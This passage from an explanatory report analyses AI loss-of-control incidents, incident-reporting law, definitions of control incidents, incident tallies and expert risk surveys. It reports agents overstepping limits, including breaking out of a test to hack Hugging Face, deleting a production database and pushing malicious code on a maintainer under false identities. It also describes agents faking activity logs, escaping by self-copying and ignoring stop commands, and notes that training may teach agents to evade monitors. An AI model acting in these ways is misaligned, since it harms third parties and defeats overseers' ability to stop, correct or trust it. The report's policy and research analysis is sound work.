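| (b) Ignored stop command, injured worker | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days if the harm to health is serious | Loss-of-control scenario; no duty to report |
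| (c) Self-copying, no harm yet | No report, unless the model deceived its developer and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition, but within 72 hours | Report within 5 days as a serious cybersecurity breach | Loss-of-control scenario; no duty to report |

Some of the answers in the table are less certain than they look. In event (b), the developer could deny that one ignored command is a "loss of control", since SB 53 doesn't define the term, and might blame a loose cable instead. That argument would be hard to sustain if the records showed that the agent received the command and carried on, but the developer would hold those records.

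Whether event (c) must be reported depends almost entirely on how the model got out. SB 53 mentions exfiltration of weights, but only where it results in death or injury. If the model found an unlocked storage account and copied itself there, leaving an accurate record in the logs, it deceived nobody and the developer need not report. If it labelled the transfer "routine backup", the deception item might apply, and the developer would have to consider whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. For a highly capable model it probably would, because evading the developer's control is one of the statute's three routes to catastrophe. A developer that preferred not to report could still reasonably argue that a single idle copy came nowhere near threatening 50 lives.

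California might also learn of event (c) through developers' risk summaries. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The next summary could well mention an escape, but it might instead describe the danger in general terms without saying that a model had escaped.

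### What an injury condition selects

California's and New York's laws therefore capture event (b) and usually miss event (c). This matters because the injury is a poor guide to the larger danger, since it depended mostly on where the worker was standing. If he had been two metres to the left, the agent would have ignored the same command for the same reason, but the machine would have hit no one and there would have been no duty to report. This would be a near-miss, an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

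Event (c) is more informative about civilizational risk because it bears on whether a loss of control persists and whether people can recover from it. Somebody can cut the power in the warehouse, but the developer of the escaped model can no longer be sure of stopping it. The developer has also learned that the model could leave and, in at least one set of circumstances, did. The kind of catastrophe Russell fears would very likely need some step like this.

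Event (c) may be less serious than it sounds. A model might copy itself because a user carelessly told it to keep its work safe no matter what, which suggests bad instructions more than a settled tendency to escape. The copy may also be unable to run, since the largest models need specialized and expensive hardware. Event (b) is somewhat relevant to the larger danger too, because an agent that ignores a stop command has resisted correction. But the injury condition would exclude every case where nobody was hurt, even though the agent resisted correction in those cases as well.

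### Reports in 2026

No developer is publicly known to have reported a 2026 incident under SB 53. The obvious candidate was the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that none of the summer's breakouts triggered the law.

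SB 53 exempts safety evaluations only in its deception item, and only if they are designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a common but overly broad explanation when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which measured hacking ability. If an agent had injured someone during the test, nothing in the law's text would have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

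The deception item arguably applied too. METR, a research organization that investigated the breach, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, though nobody had designed the test to make them do so. METR published this more than two weeks after Snow gave his view. The state's position is easier to defend on the last condition, since one can reasonably doubt that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But a condition so open to disagreement is a poor way to decide whether the state is told about an event.

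The lack of known reports is weak evidence that there were none. Reports are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. New York's reporting duty had not begun in 2026. Reports under the EU's Code go to the AI Office, and nobody is required to publish them, so an outsider might never learn of one.

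Although California had decided that the breach was not serious enough for a mandatory report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it in November for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

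### Harm thresholds and near-miss duties

The case for waiting until somebody suffers harm before requiring a report is stronger than this record suggests. SB 53 carries civil penalties, so companies need to know what it requires of them. Lawyers, engineers and officials can all check whether someone was injured. Injuries also leave evidence outside the company, such as a hospital record or an employer's accident log, so a developer that doesn't report an injury runs some risk of being found out.

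A low threshold would also produce an enormous number of reports. If the Hawley–Blumenthal definition triggered reporting, the hypothetical faulty coding model described earlier, which fails 2,000 times a day, would generate 2,000 reports a day. Officials would stop reading them, and might miss a report of an escaped model among the reports of deleted files. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 on similar grounds, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

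Supporters of early reporting want governments to have time to act. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says reporting lets them intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". The findings in SB 53 similarly aim to let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. Three of the four types of reportable incident serve this aim poorly, because they become reportable only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

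Suppose one escape in 500 leads to an injury. A state that receives reports only of injuries would learn of the problem after 500 escapes, on average. If it received reports of the escapes themselves, it would learn of the problem after the first one and have a usable estimate of how often they happen long before anyone was hurt.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting because it makes the most candid company look the most dangerous. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had had no failures.

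The strongest objection to near-miss duties is that they may discourage companies from monitoring their models. If the duty begins when a developer discovers an escape, a developer that monitors poorly has less to report. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this objection. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

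That wording fits the Hugging Face breach very closely but fits the three invented events rather badly. Neither the deleted records nor the broken wrist involves a break-in. The self-copying model would qualify only if it had to get past another company's security and put that company's secrets at risk. It might well not qualify if it rented a server with a stolen card.

Much of the argument for harm thresholds is that people can verify harm. They can also verify whether a model's weights left the developer's systems, or whether an agent kept running after a valid stop command. The EU's category for self-exfiltration shows that a reporting rule can cover such an event without requiring anyone to estimate the odds of catastrophe. California could keep its injury condition and add a short list of these events, perhaps counting a failure to stop only if the agent kept running for more than a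 few minutes, so that the portal doesn't fill with reports of slow software. Outsiders would still find these events harder to detect than injuries, so the law would also need to require monitoring and probably give inspectors access to the logs.

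## Defining and counting control incidents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies defined the term "control incident" in a set of ten voluntary practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, issued them with two security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The definition does not depend on injury or damage, so it covers events that California's injury condition leaves out. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

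The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs executive agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, so the wording has little to do with the agents themselves. A reader unaware of the order could easily think an "SI control incident" means that a superintelligence has escaped, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may qualify.

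### The terms of the US definition

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. An event that only risked becoming a control incident counts as a near-miss. Some of the agencies' examples don't involve hacking, such as an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorized ways or contacts outside parties without permission.

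The word "implicit" matters because operators rarely write down everything an agent must not do. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case from May at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. An agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. No technical barrier prevented the deletion, but an operator would hardly have wanted it, so it presumably compromised an implicit policy. However, an operator can also claim after an incident that an implicit policy existed. A company embarrassed by its agent has a reason to insist that the agent broke an unwritten rule, since otherwise the company gave it too much freedom.

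The definition sets no threshold for "significant", and the word could refer to the action or to its results. Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake on a web page by using an administrator's password it was never given. The action is serious, but the result is trivial. The practices recommend severity scoring, which lets each organization set its own threshold, but then one laboratory could report five control incidents and another fifty from identical logs.

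The agencies call an action uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This seems to cover an agent that receives a legitimate goal and chooses a forbidden means. For example, the user who told a model to keep its work safe no matter what did not direct it to copy itself to another server.

The reference to adversaries excludes two common kinds of failure. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows it as a command. A backdoored model is one that someone has deliberately altered to misbehave in certain circumstances. The agencies treat the resulting actions in both cases as instructed, so these actions fall outside the definition even if the operator never wanted them.

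Hijacked agents are excluded because the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target. Someone investigating a hijacked agent has to find the hijacker and fix the vulnerability. If the agent departed from its mandate without being hijacked, the investigator has to examine its training, its tools and the limits it was working under. The exclusion also makes a count of control incidents more useful as evidence of misalignment, because a rise in successful prompt injections would not increase it.

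Applying the exclusion is harder. *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, on the Arabic-language news site Lebanon24, relays an article from the security news site BleepingComputer that was sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The company's expert argued that usually nobody knows an agent's intent when an incident happens. The investigator has an account, its permissions and a record of actions. This emphasis suits BeyondTrust, which sells products that manage accounts and permissions, but the argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest. An organization might need weeks to find out whether a planted sentence triggered the agent's actions, and might classify the event differently once it knows.

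Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect logs. A planted message might tell an agent to send out one file, and the agent might then send out a thousand and erase the record without being told to. Or an agent might act on a message from another agent run by the same operator, and it is doubtful whether the other agent counts as an adversarial source.

### The scale and scope of the definition

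This definition is incident-scale. It applies only where an operator has set limits and can still notice that an agent has crossed them. The accompanying practices depend on the operator being able to shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, rebuild the compromised systems and restart once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. They also include building controls in the expectation that agents will "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations, which describes recurring incidents rather than a permanent end to human control.

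The definition sets no upper limit, so it would also cover the first steps of a catastrophe. But those steps would count as one control incident, just like the unauthorized payment, because persistence and recoverability are not part of the definition. The practices address the larger danger more directly than the definition does. They include advice that operators pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring, either of which could make an agent very hard to stop.

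Most critics of the guidance have called it too narrow, and they have been more concerned about businesses than about humanity. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga observes that about half of the incidents disclosed by AI laboratories in 2026 reached an outside party. His examples include an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. None of these parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so he concludes that the document does not cover them.

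That overstates the gap, since under the practices, laboratories should notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. An event at an outside company can also be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. He is right, though, that such a company gets little help in detecting the intrusion for itself. The agencies want monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. He would add the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, partly because the resulting logs are evidence not written by the agent.

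He also objects to the exclusion of adversaries, but the agencies may already have an answer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its updated incident-response guidance. The first would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the second, which is less certain, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An organization hit by a hijacked agent would then have guidance even if the definition of "control incident" still excluded such attacks.

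### A definition based on effects

Ying and his co-authors at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, wanted a definition that a computer could apply to the record of what an agent did. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, describe an agent's run as a series of steps. At step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The operator has authorized a set of actions for that state, written $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$. The action produces a change in what an outside observer can see, written $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$. The run counts as a loss of control if, at any one step, all of the following hold:

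- $a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$, meaning that the action is outside the authorized set;
- $\Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$, meaning that the observable change is not empty, so something outside the agent is different afterwards;
- no prevention mechanism interrupts the change.

The run in which an agent deleted part of a customer archive counts as a control incident. The operator had authorized the agent to sort and rename files but not to touch the archive, the files were visibly gone, and nothing stopped the deletion in time. If the file store had blocked the command, the run would not count. Ying and colleagues state that an agent has not lost control merely because it considered a forbidden action, expressed an unsafe intention or made an attempt that the system safely blocked.

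Ying and colleagues' definition is narrower than the US definition in one respect and broader in two. It does not count blocked attempts, whereas the US agencies can treat them as near-misses and ask organizations to preserve records of rejected actions. But it does not require an incident to be significant, so one unauthorized email is enough. It also does not exclude incidents caused by adversaries. Ying and colleagues chose to study agents that nobody was attacking, but an agent that obeyed a planted message would still count because it acted outside the operator's authorization.

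Taken literally, the formula can miss breaches of confidentiality. An agent that reads a confidential file and does nothing with it may leave the outside world unchanged, but most operators would say it had breached a control. This may be a problem only with the notation, because the paper's list of failure types includes access to resources outside the task.

The main advantage is that no one has to guess what the agent was trying to do. Ying and colleagues wrote the authorization rules for the simulated environment in which they tested agents, so a program could check each action against the rules. They varied three factors. Goal pressure meant urgency, such as an approaching deadline. Constraint degradation meant that the agent's prohibitions were no longer in its context. (Agents on long tasks accumulate more history than they can process, so the software around them replaces it with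 a summary, which may keep the goal but drop the rules.) Unsafe opportunity meant that the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. The agent always had a permitted way to complete the task.

The first experiment tested every combination of these factors with five models and six kinds of work, for a total of 1,200 runs. No agent lost control where the environment offered no forbidden action. Degraded constraints or an opportunity alone produced little loss of control, but the rate reached 55 percent when both were present. The rate was 62 percent in ten further kinds of work. Restoring the original rules reduced the rate to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available. In a final comparison, the rate of loss of control was 87 percent when summaries omitted the rules and zero when they kept them.

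The researchers had removed the prohibitions and put a forbidden action within reach, so that last figure does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, even though a newspaper could accurately report it as "AI agents lose control 87 percent of the time". It does show that agents can do forbidden things simply because the prohibition is no longer in their context, without having a hidden aim or resisting correction. An operator can fix this by making sure summaries keep the rules. Such a failure counts as loss of control by this definition, though it has little to do with the kind of machine Russell describes.

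PocketOS is a harder case for this method than any in the simulation. The paper distinguishes the actions an agent can take from those it is authorized to take, and loss of control occurs when the agent takes an action outside the authorized set. PocketOS had apparently given its agent the ability to delete without specifying the limits of its authority. To apply the formula, someone would first have to reconstruct the authorized set from what the company had meant, which again means relying on implicit policies.

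### The UK institute's July test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them went beyond the exercise to act on real online projects and people. On 4 August, the institute reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and offer changes to) and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm.

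The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the most that the agents could do. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but Eurasia Review warns that this is not a failure rate for products on sale. It is closer to a rate for the kind of agent that the US guidance mostly covers. CISA says it is particularly concerned about pre-deployment agents "with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

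The approach to the maintainer looks like a control incident under the US definition. No adversary had directed the agent. It was pursuing its assigned task by a route its operators had not intended, and it contacted an outsider without authorization, which is one of the agencies' examples. Given the false identities and the malicious code, few people would call the action insignificant. The agent's internet access did not authorize every use of the internet. The maintainer's refusal prevented a second and worse outcome, so one might record the contact as an incident and the failed insertion of the code as a near-miss.

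Under the definition that Ying and colleagues use, whether the attempt counts depends on which action is meant. If the action is placing the code in the project, the attempt does not count, because the code never went in. If it is submitting the code and writing to the maintainer, the attempt does count, because the agent had no authority to do so and nothing stopped its messages from reaching a real person. The second description seems more faithful to what happened. Ying and colleagues exclude actions that "the system" safely blocks, and a volunteer who happens to be suspicious is hardly part of the institute's system. If the maintainer had been tired that day, the same conduct might have exposed everyone who used the software to malicious code.

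The two definitions also produce different totals. Ying and colleagues classify whole runs, so the July test could yield at most 10 losses of control, however many actions each run contained. The US definition covers an "occurrence" involving one or more agents and any number of actions, so the same test could count as one incident, 10, or 19. The total would be zero under a reporting rule that depended on injury.

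### Tallies of incidents

Published counts vary far more than this. The Loss of Control Observatory, which Bollinger and colleagues cite for its hundreds of real-world cases, recorded over 300 in July 2026 and had passed 1,600 for the year by late August. A database kept in Vienna lists 30 incidents since 2022. TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026. The article's author puts the true number at over 80 by his own tally, close to the "80 known incidents" that California's attorney general mentioned when he sued OpenAI.

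| Source | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Cases, mostly from posts on X | Over 1,600 in 2026 by late August |
| Vienna database | Incidents | 30 since 2022 |
| Four laboratories, in TechRadar | Disclosed accounts | About 30, July to October 2026 |
| Author's tally in TechRadar | Laboratory reports and documented instances | Over 80 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorized actions, or runs containing them | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
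| One laboratory, in Lebanon24 | Incidents among evaluations | 6 in 141,006 |
| Cloud Security Alliance survey, in IT Brew | Businesses with at least one incident | 65 percent |

These estimates measure different things. The Observatory looks for evidence of scheming, or deception by the system, and neither scheming nor control incidents are a subset of the other. A chatbot that falsely claims to have checked a calculation may look like a schemer, although it has crossed no boundary that its operator set. An agent that openly deletes an archive against instructions and then accurately describes what it did has caused a control incident without scheming. Most of the failures that Ying and colleagues produced would probably not count as scheming either, because an agent can hardly conceal that it broke a rule it no longer has in view.

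The Observatory relies on posts on X, so it can find only behaviour that a user noticed, thought strange and chose to publish. Its figures therefore over-represent widely used products and the kind of people who post about AI. A screenshot may leave out the instruction that explains the behaviour, and some posts may be jokes or made up. The agent's own explanation, often the most striking part of a story, is weak evidence of why it acted. The US agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family cross-check them, but few X users can do either.

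Laboratories, by contrast, hold detailed logs and can establish what an agent did, but outsiders learn only what the laboratories choose to disclose. Little of what happens inside a laboratory would normally reach X, and a laboratory would rarely hear about one customer's strange exchange with a chatbot. Reports from X and from laboratories might therefore have very few cases in common, even if everyone agreed on a definition.

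Even within a single source, the total can be several times larger depending on what counts as one incident. The roughly 30 accounts and the tally of over 80 both concern laboratories' agents, and they may differ partly because one account can describe several incidents. The July breach of Hugging Face could count as one incident, one per agent that took part, or one per system they entered. On X, ten people may post about a single failure, and whoever compiles the count has to recognize that all ten posts describe the same one.

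The Observatory also grades its cases by severity, which is more useful for judging danger than the total number of cases. A month with 300 cases of chatbots misreporting their work would be less alarming than a month with 30 cases of agents continuing to run after someone tried to stop them.

### Rates and trends

Only two of the tallies in the table come with a total number of runs. The UK institute found unauthorized actions in about one run in 12. The laboratory described in Lebanon24 found one incident in about 23,500 evaluations, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. The institute had connected its agents to the internet and removed safeguards. A laboratory's full set of evaluations presumably includes many in which the agent could not reach anything outside the test, and Ying and colleagues observed no loss of control when agents had no opportunity for it. The laboratory may also have counted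 only the most serious cases. Neither rate can be applied to the other setting, let alone to a business that uses a finished product.

The 65 percent in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and the laboratory's rate of one in 23,500 could both be true. If every task had that failure rate, a business that ran 25,000 tasks would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one incident. The survey also used a broader definition, counting any agent-related incident that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. A prompt injection that leaked customer records would count, although the US agencies exclude it.

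The Observatory's figures for 2026 appear to show a rise, with a total of 1,600 over nearly eight months, or a little over 200 a month, and more than 300 in July. This does not necessarily mean that agents were becoming less controllable, because the number of posts depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, how often somebody notices, and how often that person posts. If use doubles and users become 50% more likely to post what they see, the count triples with no change in the agents' behaviour. If use quadruples and the rate of misbehaviour halves, the count doubles even though each session has become safer. The Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and may well have led people to post things that they would have ignored in May.

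A rise in the number of incidents still matters because it means society has more failures to deal with. But more use leads to more failures, so showing that agents are getting worse requires the rate of failures relative to use.

Laboratories can also disclose incidents months after they happen. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days, until late September. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in the autumn that included incidents from spring and summer. Some of the surge would also come from laboratories searching old logs that nobody had previously had a reason to read.

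A falling count could mislead too. If training penalizes only the misconduct that monitors catch, an agent may learn to avoid being caught. Fewer incidents would then be recorded, even though the tendency behind them remained. The US agencies advise laboratories to recover from incidents during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misconduct harder to detect.

Better records would remove some of these difficulties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May NIST workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and recommended common formats for documenting them. The October practices call for organizations to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, and to share details with the public where appropriate. Eurasia Review calls for near-miss records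 that are comparable across borders and cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. With those fields, a reader could sort the same cases under either the US definition or Ying and colleagues' definition. To calculate a rate, the reader would also need the number of comparable runs that ended without an incident, which is not on Eurasia Review's list.

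## What expert estimates of loss of control refer to

No civilizational-scale loss of control has happened, so the figures people quote for it are judgments of probability. Researchers mostly collect these judgments by surveying specialists. The meaning of each figure depends on the exact question and on how the respondent understood it.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those invited.

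### Three versions of one question

Every version of the question is about the probability of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over decisions that shape society, whether or not people die. The words "similarly permanent" exclude anything people could recover from, so the outcome is civilizational in scale. Each respondent saw only one version, and the versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they specify a time period.

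| Cause named | Period | Survey | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| "future AI advances" | None | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

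Only one version of the question mentions control, and in that version the failure to control AI causes the disaster. A respondent might expect AI systems to escape everyone's control, kill a million people and then be defeated by governments working together, but that scenario would not count toward her answer. The 10 percent is an estimate of one way that loss of control could end, and someone who gave it might consider loss of control itself far more likely.

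The narrower question had the higher median in both years, 10 percent against 5. It would be incoherent for a single person to give both answers. Let $A$ be the outcome caused by AI advances, and $C$ the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. People can fail to control advanced AI only if somebody has built it, so every future in $C$ is also in $A$, and $P(C) \le P(A)$. But $A$ also includes futures outside $C$, such as one where terrorists kill everyone with a virus that an obedient AI system designed for them.

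That rule applies to one person's beliefs about one period. The two versions match on period, since neither sets one, but their medians come from different people, so no respondent contradicted herself. Random assignment should still make the groups alike apart from chance. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred surveys. The much smaller groups of 2022 differed in the same direction.

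The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few respondents change their answers. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent across versions. The highest share must be from the control version, because it was the only one with a median of 10 percent. If two in every hundred respondents to that version had answered 5 percent instead of 10, its median would also have been below 10 percent.

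Part of the remaining gap may arise because people sometimes mistakenly rate a detailed story as more probable than the broader event that includes it, and naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture. The wording also allows respondents to assume an inability to control AI and estimate only how likely it would then be to cause the outcome. Someone who thought the inability 50 percent likely, and thought it would have a 20 percent chance of causing the disaster if it arose, should have answered 10 percent but would have answered 20 percent on this conditional reading.

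Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question left the median at 5 percent and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or they may not have thought much about the time frame when answering either version.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

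All three versions together drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2 percent. Of these respondents, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The pooled mean is very close to the general version's, so the other two versions must together have averaged about 18 percent too, though one may have been well above that and the other below.

These are the latest results in the series, but the answers predate every incident of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers also varied very widely around the median of 10 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for a survey of the same date, with some answers as high as 100 percent.

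Journalists tend to leave out part of the outcome that researchers were asked about. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) presented the 2023 results as being about extinction alone. Two researchers could both answer 8 percent, with one assigning 7 percent to extinction and 1 percent to survival without power, and the other assigning 1 percent to extinction and 7 percent to survival without power. The headline would be roughly right about the first researcher's answer and badly wrong about the second's. Portfolio does warn its readers that the question covered more than extinction.

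Estimates can differ far more when both the audience and a single word of the question change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers asked the audience at a public Harvard University event an adapted form of the general question, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. Most of the difference from answers to the original question probably comes from who chose to attend, but by adding "unimpeded", the researchers were arguably also asking people to imagine a world in which nobody slows AI down.

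### Estimates with a more exact event

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on earlier questions, to predict mostly outcomes that can later be checked. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

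Neither of these is an estimate of loss of control. Forecasters thought the smaller event would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and some expected people to use AI deliberately as a weapon. An attack in which the AI did exactly what the attacker wanted would therefore count as the smaller event. A takeover that permanently left humanity unable to direct its future would not count as the larger catastrophe if nobody died. The institute's choice to measure deaths is still defensible, since people can count them, whereas nobody could ever confirm that humanity had lost control for good.

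The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made control his subject. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that misaligned AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

1. People become able to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand their own situation (65 percent).
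2. They have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would (40 percent).
4. Some systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

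$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith's six-premise calculation originally gave about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. The original calculation is useful here because readers can stop at an earlier premise. The first four premises give about 13.5 percent for very costly power-seeking that people might still reverse, and adding the fifth gives 5.4 percent for permanent disempowerment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) keeps the last two premises separate as well, so a reader who thinks that a humanity living comfortably without power has not lost its prospects can lower the sixth probability without changing the fifth.

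Carlsmith's date matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the "irreversible loss of human control over AI" as a hazard, meaning a chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant $h$ a month, the probability over $T$ months is

$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

With $h = 0.01$, this gives a probability of about 11 percent over one year and 70 percent over ten. Two experts who quote those figures may agree about how dangerous AI is and differ only in the period they are considering.

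The period an estimate covers can easily change when others report it, as happened with a public warning in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent "within the next decade". Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's period correctly, but the summary at the top of the article attaches the 10 percent to "this decade", which had about four years left. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years is about a 4 percent chance over four. The same article says that researchers fear an "unintended loss of control" and, a few paragraphs later, describes the agents that hacked Hugging Face, so a reader could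 easily take the 10 percent as the chance of more events like that one rather than the chance of extinction.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The words "catastrophic and irreversible" make clear that he means loss of control on a civilizational scale, but "meaningful" and "very near" leave the probability and the period unspecified.

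The table also includes two more individual estimates, collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and a late 2025 survey from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the survey, 272 experts rated 24 separate risks over several rounds.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Stated conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI | None | None | Median 10% |
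| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger event | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2050 | Slow or rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 1% or 5% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
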